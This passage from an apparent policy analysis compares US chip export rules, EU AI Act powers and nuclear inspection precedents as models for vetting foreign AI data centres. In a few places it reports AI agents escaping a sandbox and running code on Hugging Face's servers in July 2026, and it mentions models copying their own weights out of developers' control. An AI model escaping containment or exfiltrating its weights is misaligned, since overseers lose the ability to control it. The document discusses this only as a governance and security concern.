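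### The security conditions of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, contained the standard that the 2024 programme lacked. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and rewrote the data-centre programme. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the conditions that an approved operator would have had to meet.

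Operators would have had to follow the US government's strictest cloud-security baseline, which RAND uses for SL4, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. They would have needed windowless server rooms, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. They would have had to screen everyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They would also have needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

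The most advanced weights had to be kept on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit the output rate of every interface to the weights to what the job required. If that rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

The six-month test is stricter than it sounds. Copying a terabyte in six months takes only about 63 kilobytes per second, and a thief might settle for a reduced copy of 100 gigabytes, which takes a tenth of that. Nearly any interface that serves many customers would exceed both rates. The condition would still have allowed a business to sell access to a model, but the business would have had to treat each such interface as a possible route for theft.

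The operator would also have reported twice a year how many chips it had at each facility, including those it had lost, broken or resold. If it had violated the terms, it could have lost its approval in one country or worldwide.

None of this directly addresses what an AI system does on its own. The baseline's general restrictions on network connections would have helped with containment, but no condition required the operator to test a sandbox from inside, give someone authority to stop a run, or report an escaped agent. An operator could have passed its yearly assessment while hosting an environment like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026.

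For the most dangerous work, the Diffusion Rule relied more on location than on vetting. Approved operators could not train the most advanced models outside a group of close allies without permission. An approved company from the United States or one of those allies could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any single country outside the group, and an American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Because these limits concern where the chips are, A could check them by counting chips, without learning anything about a laboratory's practices.

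BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. So nobody knows how many foreign operators could have met the conditions, or whether the outside assessors would have caught those that didn't.

### Approvals for the Gulf and for China

That same month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI. It included a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips to each of two companies, the Emirati G42 and the Saudi Humain, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Its announcement didn't list the requirements, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they resembled the abandoned rule.

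Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) replaced individual approvals for the Emirates with a general rule on 10 July 2026. The rule lets government agencies there, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. It also covers G42, its subsidiaries including Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries. Any other company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide. The secretary consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and considers American interests and the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record".

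The rule sets no security level for data centres and doesn't require containment. It also approves companies, whereas the 2024 programme approved particular sites, and it leaves the address column blank for G42 and Core42. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, BIS justified the new status by citing the defence partnership, the AI framework, Emirati help in a military operation and the UAE's own export controls. These are reasons to trust the Emirates as a partner, but they don't show that a data centre in Abu Dhabi could keep out a state's hackers.

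Washington may have attached private conditions that do more than the public ones. It has good reason to keep each site's details secret, but it could still publish the standard that sites must meet, as BIS did in January 2025.

OpenAI is one of the eight American companies. The rule took effect on a Friday, and OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers the next day. Nothing suggests that a site in the Emirates was involved, but the incident illustrates that a company's nationality is weak evidence of how well it contains its AI.

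The Emirati rule's approvals for G42 and Core42 end automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. An expiry date like this would suit vetting very well, because A could ask new questions without first having to prove a violation. However, BIS's test for that date is whether the two companies have become American companies. If they haven't, they will have to apply again.

For China, BIS came a little closer to asking about security. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip licences with case-by-case review. One condition is that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips to verify their performance. A test can show whether a chip exceeds the permitted speed, but "sufficient" security means little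 until somebody specifies which attackers the procedures have to stop.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can rent time on American chips in a third country instead of importing them. BIS had allowed this since January 2009, when it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

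BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large volume of compute to companies with their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, the Data Center Validated End-User programme and the control on model weights.

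The new control continues after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence for the change, even if the operator wasn't a party to the original sale. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

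Exporters have to ask the data centre who owns and controls its customers. If it can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that this extends to indirect customers, such as a firm from an unrestricted country that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company. A could usefully copy the presumption, so that an operator that refused to answer questions about containment would be treated like one that had failed.

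Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient or its parent is headquartered in the United States, provided they report all transactions monthly. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries already faced a similar requirement. The Emirates keep their separate arrangement, which exempts only companies and agencies on the approved list.

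Neither the rule's statement of purpose nor the conditions that the law firms describe include a test of how well a data centre protects weights or contains agents. BIS could raise either subject when it reviews an application case by case, but it hasn't said that it will. The rule's stated aim is to keep certain companies from training and running advanced models on American chips. That aim doesn't cover a badly guarded data centre in Malaysia that serves only Malaysian customers.

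| US measure | Test of protection against theft | Test of containment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre programme, October 2024 | Plans for each site, with no fixed minimum | None stated | Rescinded |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Detailed standard with a yearly outside assessment | None stated | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| China chip rule, January 2026 | "Sufficient security procedures" | None stated | Case-by-case review |
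| UAE rule, July 2026 | None stated | None stated | In force |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | None stated | None stated | In force, open for comments |

A government worried mainly about a rival's military power has good reason to care most about who uses the chips. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop people from getting around existing restrictions, and the rule should be judged by that purpose. But the United States has given up its only detailed security standard for foreign AI data centres and hasn't replaced it.

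Even the narrower control may be difficult to enforce. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that officials doubted they already had it. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so somebody may challenge the rule in court. Customer checks can also help only if the customer is what it claims to be. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

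### How much computing the threshold allows

An aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million triggers the November rule. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and taking the highest result across bit lengths. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the figure as about 750, citing TechCrunch.

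How large a model could somebody train with that? At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40 per cent of this, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The total is then

0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The run in this example uses about a ninth as many.

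| Training run | Operations | Time needed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed prohibition | 10^24 | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| GPT-4 (Epoch's estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 3 months |

These results depend on the assumed number format and utilisation. Training with 8-bit numbers, where it works, would roughly double the operations and halve the times. At 30 per cent utilisation, the 90-day run would come to 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The biggest uncertainty is how quickly better algorithms will let developers train more capable models with the same allowance.

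The threshold would make it very slow to train a 2026 frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but a Chinese company could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 within six months. It could also use 750 chips to improve or run an existing open model. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The Diffusion Rule's licence exemption for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much.

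BIS adds up what all the restricted companies receive at one data centre. Ten companies renting 100 chips each would exceed the threshold together, although none could train a large model. BIS also counts linked data centres as one if they share work as a single unit. But a company could rent 700 chips at each of three unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at every site. It could run separate experiments at each, but it couldn't easily combine the chips for one training run, because BIS would then count the sites as one.

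A vetting threshold of 12 million TPP would catch many harmless programmes along with the serious ones, so it would suit requests for information better than demands to enter facilities.

### Permission to sell in Europe

The European Union makes few of the chips that foreign laboratories need, but it has a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company developed it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

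The act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity requirement covers theft more directly than any US chip rule now in force. The accompanying code of practice also covers containment to some extent. Under the code, developers should assess the risk of loss of control and report within five days if a model copies its own weights out of their control.

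The Commission can first ask a developer for documents and information, including information about its security practices. If the answers aren't enough, or it has grounds to suspect a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts can request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's usual interface or other technical means. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

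This is probably the closest thing any government has to a legal power to vet a foreign developer, but it falls short of an inspection. The experts would examine a model, and the provisions on general-purpose models include nothing about entering a data centre in California or Hangzhou. The Commission could ask for a register of copies of the weights, but it would have to judge the register on paper, where a laboratory can most easily look good.

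Tying the rules to sale in Europe can also miss some of the most worrying systems, because the act doesn't generally apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. A developer could keep its strongest model for its own research and sell Europeans a weaker one. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so the Commission's power to evaluate it would have been doubtful at best, even though the victim had a large office in Paris. The Commission could still ask about the infrastructure if the developer kept a model it sells in Europe on the same machines.

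A company can also delay or withhold its release in Europe if the Commission asks more than the European market is worth to it. Doing so would be expensive for a large American developer. A Chinese laboratory that earns almost nothing in Europe and publishes its weights for download has much less to lose, although the act doesn't exempt open models with systemic risk from the security duties.

### Certifying a country's rules

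Inspecting each laboratory takes many specialists. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes certifying countries instead and having each one supervise its own companies. An international organisation would check whether a country's laws and regulators meet agreed standards for AI. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries.

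The proposal draws on aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines and leaves inspecting the airlines to those governments. Individual states then impose the penalties. After the US aviation authority downgraded Mexico's oversight in May 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add new services to the United States until the authority restored the rating in September 2023. The downgrade applied even to airlines with good safety records, so the whole industry had a reason to press the government for better supervision.

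The other model is the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that reviews countries' rules against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those with weaknesses. It cannot fine anybody, but banks become more cautious about countries on the list. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The Emirates were on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and passed a series of reforms to get off it.

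Certification is attractive to a rival because B's own officials would enter B's laboratories, while A's experts would meet the regulators and never see a test environment. This would be much easier to reconcile with the Chinese wish to keep core technology private. Certification would also cover laboratories A had never heard of, if B's regulators knew about them.

But A would have to trust those regulators, and in AI it would learn late if that trust was misplaced. Failures of aviation oversight lead to public crashes that investigators from several countries examine, whereas a thief who gets past a laboratory's security may leave no trace. A regulator may also do exactly what the standard requires but have nobody on its staff who could notice a flaw in a sandbox. A could reduce this risk by asking to watch a few of B's inspections, chosen at random, which is a much smaller request than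 inspecting every laboratory.

Trager and colleagues limit the proposal to civilian AI because states would be unlikely to accept it for military programmes. A government could therefore pass certification while moving its most dangerous work to a military laboratory. The threat of a trade penalty is also less credible against larger countries. Soon most goods will have some AI in their supply chain, so banning such goods from China would mean banning most Chinese imports.

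The November chip rule already contains a rough version of this idea. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in its export system. For the five newly controlled countries, it will also consider how effective their export controls are and how well they cooperate on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). That same month, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so pressure on a whole country may produce information that A would otherwise have to collect itself.

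BIS lacks a published standard that a country could meet. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. Mexico, by contrast, knew what it had to fix. A government that doesn't know why it is on a list has less reason to reform and more reason to suspect a commercial motive.

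### Buyers who can go elsewhere

These conditions bind only those who need the supply. G42 will answer many questions to get 35,000 of the best chips, but a Chinese laboratory that trains at home on Chinese chips needs no American licence and so has no reason to answer any. China's largest laboratories are in between, since they still want foreign chips but have been ordering fewer of those they can get. Attaching conditions therefore works best on customers, whose programmes are mostly well behind the frontier, and worst on the rival whose programme most worries A.

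Conditions can also drive a buyer away, as happened with India's supercomputers. Each condition adds a little to the appeal of a slower chip that comes without visits or reports, and sales of that chip fund a better one. Once a second supplier offers good enough chips without such conditions, A loses both the sale and its view of the buyer's programme.

A can therefore impose only a limited number of conditions, and it should apply them where failure would be worst. A strict standard for the few sites that hold frontier weights or run powerful agents would cause less resentment than monthly paperwork for every data centre in a region. It would also be easier to find enough qualified people to check compliance.

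After A delivers chips, it can still stop new shipments, repairs and software support, but the delivered chips will keep working for years. A could therefore deliver chips in instalments, with a containment test before each. If B objects that it can't build a business on chips that might stop arriving, A could promise to halt deliveries only for failures on a published list.

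## What nuclear inspections and nuclear security visits teach

Inspectors have entered foreign nuclear sites for more than sixty years, so the nuclear field is a natural place for a government to learn how outsiders get into a country that isn't buying anything from them. But people use "nuclear inspection" for two different practices, and the better-known one is less useful for judging security.

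Suppose a research reactor in state B keeps 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, in a vault. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, measures the uranium. If all 40 kilograms are there, B passes, even if the vault's lock is broken and the guard is asleep. This is a safeguards inspection, done to find out whether B's government has diverted the material to weapons. A physical protection reviewer would instead examine the lock, the guard and the alarm to find out whether a thief could get at the uranium.

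Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect cheating by B's government, while a physical protection review checks how well B is protected against theft by others. Whether someone could steal B's model weights is a physical protection question. Safeguards are also relevant because A needs to know whether B has shown it every laboratory.

### Safeguards step by step

B starts by declaring its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and gives the IAEA the design of each facility. Inspectors visit during construction and afterwards to confirm that the building matches the design, including where its pipes lead.

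The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At the end of each period, often a year, staff take stock and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A store that opens the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 30 and ships 20 should hold 110. If staff measure 109.7, then 0.3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because instruments have errors and material sticks to the inside of pipes. The IAEA worries about a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a very large plant, normal errors can exceed these amounts. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten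 bombs.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera recorded nobody opening it, the contents should be the same as last time. Inspectors also compare the operator's books with the reports B sent to the agency, measure a selection of items and send samples to a laboratory. Once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state.

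The timing of inspections depends on how quickly B could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, and it repeated this goal in a letter to Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq accepted safeguards in the 1970s. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared uranium where Iraq said it was. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They discovered that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. One used large electromagnets, a method from the American wartime programme that many specialists considered obsolete. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air when inspectors tried to photograph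 trucks carrying the equipment away.

Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the rooms the inspectors knew. The inspectors had accounted correctly for what Iraq declared, but they lacked information about anything it left out, and in practice they kept to the declared facilities. The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed a specific reason, and a state could refuse and accept the political consequences, as North Korea did in 1993.

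The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that its board approved as a model text in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make sensitive equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site, they can ask for access to another building there with two hours' notice.

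Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for uranium particles, which are very hard to clean away. In 2003, Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before it let inspectors take samples there, and the samples still contained enriched uranium that didn't match Iran's declarations.

Inspectors with more access have more chances to learn secrets, so the protocol also provides for managed access, which lets the host protect commercial secrets, safety, and information that would help others build weapons. For example, the host might cover a machine or turn off a screen. The arrangements must still let the inspectors answer their question, so if the host can't show them a room, it has to find another way to satisfy them.

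Brazil, which has never accepted the Additional Protocol, negotiated something similar for its enrichment plant at Resende in 2004. It wanted to hide the design of its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and had put panels around them. The inspectors needed to check the uranium going in and coming out. They eventually accepted a restricted view with access to the pipes around the machines, which was enough to do that.

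An AI laboratory could cover a screen or a whiteboard in the same way. But the inspectors in Brazil could do their checks without seeing what was secret. An inspector checking security has to look at the locks, permissions and alarms, which are among the details a laboratory would most like to hide.

### What the IAEA can and can't conclude today

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the scale of the work in 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 checked seals. The work covered over 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. (Xinhua gives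 the number of states as 191.)

The agency reaches different kinds of conclusions about different states. The 2025 results for most of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all their nuclear material, were as follows:

| States | Position | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Additional Protocol in force, evaluation finished | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
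| 63 | Additional Protocol in force, evaluation still open | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| 32 | No Additional Protocol in force | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| 11 | An outdated agreement for states with little or no material | None |

The result in the first row is the "broader conclusion". Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) explains that the IAEA reaches it only if it finds no sign of diversion, of misuse of declared facilities, or of undeclared material and activities. At the end of 2022 the agency had reached this conclusion for 74 states, so the total rose by only one in three years. A should expect to wait a long time before it can say that a country has no hidden AI laboratories. In the meantime, it could copy the wording of the second row and state only what it knows about the sites B has declared.

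The countries that matter most for frontier AI are also among those where nuclear safeguards are weakest. The United States and China are two of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and these states volunteer facilities for inspection. The IAEA doesn't have access to all of their nuclear sites, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that its conclusions cover only "selected facilities". Full safeguards apply to states that have promised never to build nuclear weapons, and neither the United States nor China has made a similar promise about AI.

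Inspectors can lose access quickly, as they did in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA could not draw any conclusion that year about material previously declared at several of them. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) blames Iran's "persistent lack of cooperation". The IAEA later had to withdraw its inspectors. In September 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that they had verified nothing on the ground for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power station in June, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. If a state threatens to sabotage an AI programme to win access, and then carries out the threat, it could lose the access it already has.

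### Asking to see another country's locks

Physical protection has no equivalent of the safeguards system. The main treaty obliges states to protect nuclear material but gives nobody the right to inspect, and the IAEA's detailed guidelines are voluntary. Outsiders have nevertheless reviewed security at many foreign nuclear sites by asking, paying or waiting to be invited.

| Case | Who asked | What outsiders saw | What the host withheld | What followed a poor result |
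|---|---|---|---|---|
| US visits to sites holding US-supplied material | The United States | Guards, fences, alarms and some stores | Entry to some buildings and sites | Advice, and sometimes American money or removal of the material |
| IAEA advisory missions | The host | What the host agreed to include | Anything else, and usually the report | Recommendations |
| Russia, early 1990s to 2014 | The United States offered help and Russia accepted | Many warhead and material sites | The most sensitive weapons buildings | Upgrades at American expense |
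| Pakistan, from 2001 | The United States offered help and Pakistan accepted | Reportedly none of the weapons sites | The sites, and where the equipment went | No inspection result on which to act |

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) contains the best evidence on the first case. The United States had exported nuclear material under agreements that, except for three older ones, required recipients to protect it adequately. American teams had been visiting the sites since 1974 to see whether they did. None of the 27 agreements in force gave the teams a right to check, so every visit needed the host's permission.

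The teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. The sites met the IAEA's guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown because the team couldn't assess the site or the records were missing. Sites therefore fell short on 44 per cent of the visits with known results. The hosts were partners of the United States and had a strong interest in protecting their own uranium from theft. A should therefore expect to find real weaknesses even in a friendly laboratory that is trying hard.

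More worryingly, American teams took five years or longer to return after 13 of the 21 failures. The responsible agencies told GAO that embassy staff and other technical visitors sometimes checked the repairs instead. But the agencies had no systematic way of following up.

American teams also had trouble reaching the most important sites. They aimed to visit every country holding the most dangerous quantities of American material at least once every five years. GAO found that they had met this goal for two countries and missed it for an estimated 21. Four years later, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported that American teams had gone more than 20 years without visiting 11 foreign sites with more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department blamed political challenges, including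 access, and technical concerns.

When Congress asked in 1992, US officials could confirm the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the country had exported, less than 7 per cent. Most agreements let the United States request an inventory, but it rarely did so, partly because it would have had to reciprocate. To get a list of the few Australian facilities holding American material, for instance, it would have had to report on hundreds of its own facilities that held Australian material. Under a mutual arrangement for AI, the country with more laboratories and data centres would likewise have more to declare, which gives the leader another reason to dislike such an arrangement.

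### What a visit could change

The quality of the visits varied widely. Staff at one site called theirs a "tour" and received no written recommendations afterward. In another country, officials said they had learned "quite a lot". At a third site, the American team recommended fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers, and the host acted on the advice. When GAO's auditors visited that site, they weren't allowed into the building that held the most sensitive material, but they saw an armed guard outside it and workers putting up a fence.

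Some hosts were less receptive. At one research reactor, the site supervisor told the visitors that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. Another country refused American help with upgrades for nine years, until the removal of all its highly enriched uranium settled the matter. Two others accepted help only after reaching agreements with the United States on other nuclear questions.

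The United States could respond to a poor result by paying for better security in less wealthy countries or by taking dangerous material back. By 2011 it had taken back more than 1,240 kilograms. A could pay for better doors in B, but it can't take back a model that B trained itself. The United States also had a legal right, which it had never used, to demand the return of its material if a partner without nuclear weapons tested a bomb or abandoned its IAEA safeguards.

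Export licences worked better. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which an American team visited a site after the country applied for highly enriched uranium. A chip exporter has the same leverage before it delivers the chips.

GAO recommended that the United States seek access rights in new agreements. The agencies generally disagreed because they considered such rights unnecessary and thought demanding them could harm sensitive relationships. They may have been right about the relationships, since partners had let US teams into many sites without any right of access. But without that right, the teams had no way into sites where the host had something to hide or simply didn't want visitors. A sensible compromise for A would be to write a minimum number of visits into the agreement and rely on goodwill for any others.

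The Energy Department also defended its record by noting that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign site since the 1970s. GAO objected that this is a poor measure when the government can't account for everything it exported. It would be a worse measure for AI because copying a model's weights, unlike stealing a fuel rod, leaves nothing missing.

### Missions by invitation

The IAEA runs a gentler review, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service. When a government invites a mission, the IAEA assembles a team of experts from several countries. They read the host's laws and regulations, visit facilities the host has chosen, and compare what they find with the guidelines. The host receives a confidential report with recommendations. It can publish the report, ignore it, or invite another team later to check for improvements. By the end of 2010, the service had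 carried out 49 missions in about 30 countries.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a host to be honest. An official who wants a bigger security budget can show visitors the weakest part of a site without worrying that a foreign newspaper will describe it. But other governments can't judge the site from a report they haven't read. The countries that invite missions may also be the ones that take security most seriously.

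A could build on this by making its tolerance depend on B inviting such a mission and on the team telling A whether B has fixed the serious faults by an agreed date. The details would stay with B. A would learn less than from its own inspection, but B's security service might allow this arrangement.

### Russia lets the Americans in, for a while

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia had thousands of warheads and hundreds of tonnes of material for making more, but little money for guards. The US Congress began funding help that year. American specialists and their Russian colleagues installed fences, alarms, cameras and better accounting systems. By about 2010 they had improved security at 110 Russian warhead and material sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO*, an account of an audit of the programme.

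American officials needed to enter the buildings to see whether the money was well spent. The Russian security services worried that the Americans would learn about warheads, and refused access to some of the most sensitive parts of the weapons complex. The two sides spent years working out compromises. They limited the number of visitors, and in some places the Americans accepted photographs or videos taken by Russian staff.

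The United States and Russia could not always find a compromise. The United States helped pay for a large building at Mayak, in the Urals, to store plutonium from dismantled weapons. American officials wanted to confirm that the plutonium had come from weapons, but the necessary measurements might have revealed something about the weapons' design. The two governments had still not settled the question when Russia started filling the building in 2006.

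Russia let the United States, its old adversary, help guard its nuclear warheads and material when Russia was poor, both governments feared the same thieves, and the American visitors supplied equipment as well as asking questions. These conditions didn't last. In December 2010, GAO reported "considerable progress" at the warhead and material sites but doubted that Russia's leaders were committed to continuing. At the end of 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, it told the United States that it would stop most of the joint work. After that, the Americans had far fewer ways to learn whether the alarms they had paid for still worked.

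American and Chinese weapons scientists had a smaller exchange between 1994 and 1999, which included a joint demonstration in Beijing of ways to protect and account for nuclear material. It ended amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American warhead designs. A dispute about spying could end an AI vetting arrangement even if the inspectors had behaved perfectly.

### Pakistan takes the equipment

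After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani personnel also came to the United States for training.

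Pakistan reportedly wouldn't let the Americans see the weapons sites and was reluctant to reveal how or even where it used the equipment. It had reason to be careful, because a list of those places would have been very valuable to anyone planning to seize or destroy the weapons, including the United States. The American government also considered sharing the technology that prevents an unauthorised person from arming a warhead, but decided against it. Pakistani officials also feared that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

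A laboratory in B would have the same fear about a security chip or monitoring program from A, especially if A had been threatening sabotage. A could instead publish designs and training materials and let B build its own version. The aid may well have made Pakistan's weapons safer. But if A's tolerance depends on evidence, donating equipment provides very little of it, since afterwards A knows only what it sent.

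### The access that states have agreed to

Pakistan and the United States were at least nominally allies, but arms control treaties between enemies sometimes allow much more access. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this as an example of what rivals have accepted. They analysed 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

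In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time and use inspectors from an international institution in only 4.9 per cent of cases. Treaties with many members use institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. This is because two states need only two inspection teams, while ten states inspecting one another would have to arrange 90 combinations of inspector and host. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

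The database includes ten clauses that forbid a state from interfering with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation, and seven that forbid hiding things from them. All of these are in bilateral treaties. An agreement between the United States and China not to conceal large data centres would therefore have good precedents, and it would not require visits.

These numbers describe what treaties allow, which may differ from what happens. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none ever has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such inspections go unused when the suspect has a powerful protector. The treaties also concern arms control, so their inspectors look for forbidden or excess weapons. Thirty foreign inspectors at the gate of a missile factory can count missiles for years without learning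 how well the factory guards its blueprints.

States may be slower to accept security reviews, because the results could help a thief and the reviews have less tradition behind them. For decades governments have called physical protection a national responsibility, a principle repeated in the IAEA's guidelines. No such principle yet binds governments on AI laboratories, and they could agree on visits more easily before one takes hold.

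### Uranium on a shelf, weights on a server

Safeguards work because fissile material is hard to make and stays where it is put. Chips are the AI equivalent. An inspector can count them, seal a rack, point a camera at the door and ask where a missing unit went. The whole safeguards procedure, from declaration to annual conclusion, could therefore apply to chips with fairly few changes.

The accounting formula fails for model weights. Suppose a laboratory declares three copies and a thief makes a fourth. The laboratory still has three at the next stocktaking, so the formula gives zero, and an inspector who relied on it would report that nothing was missing.

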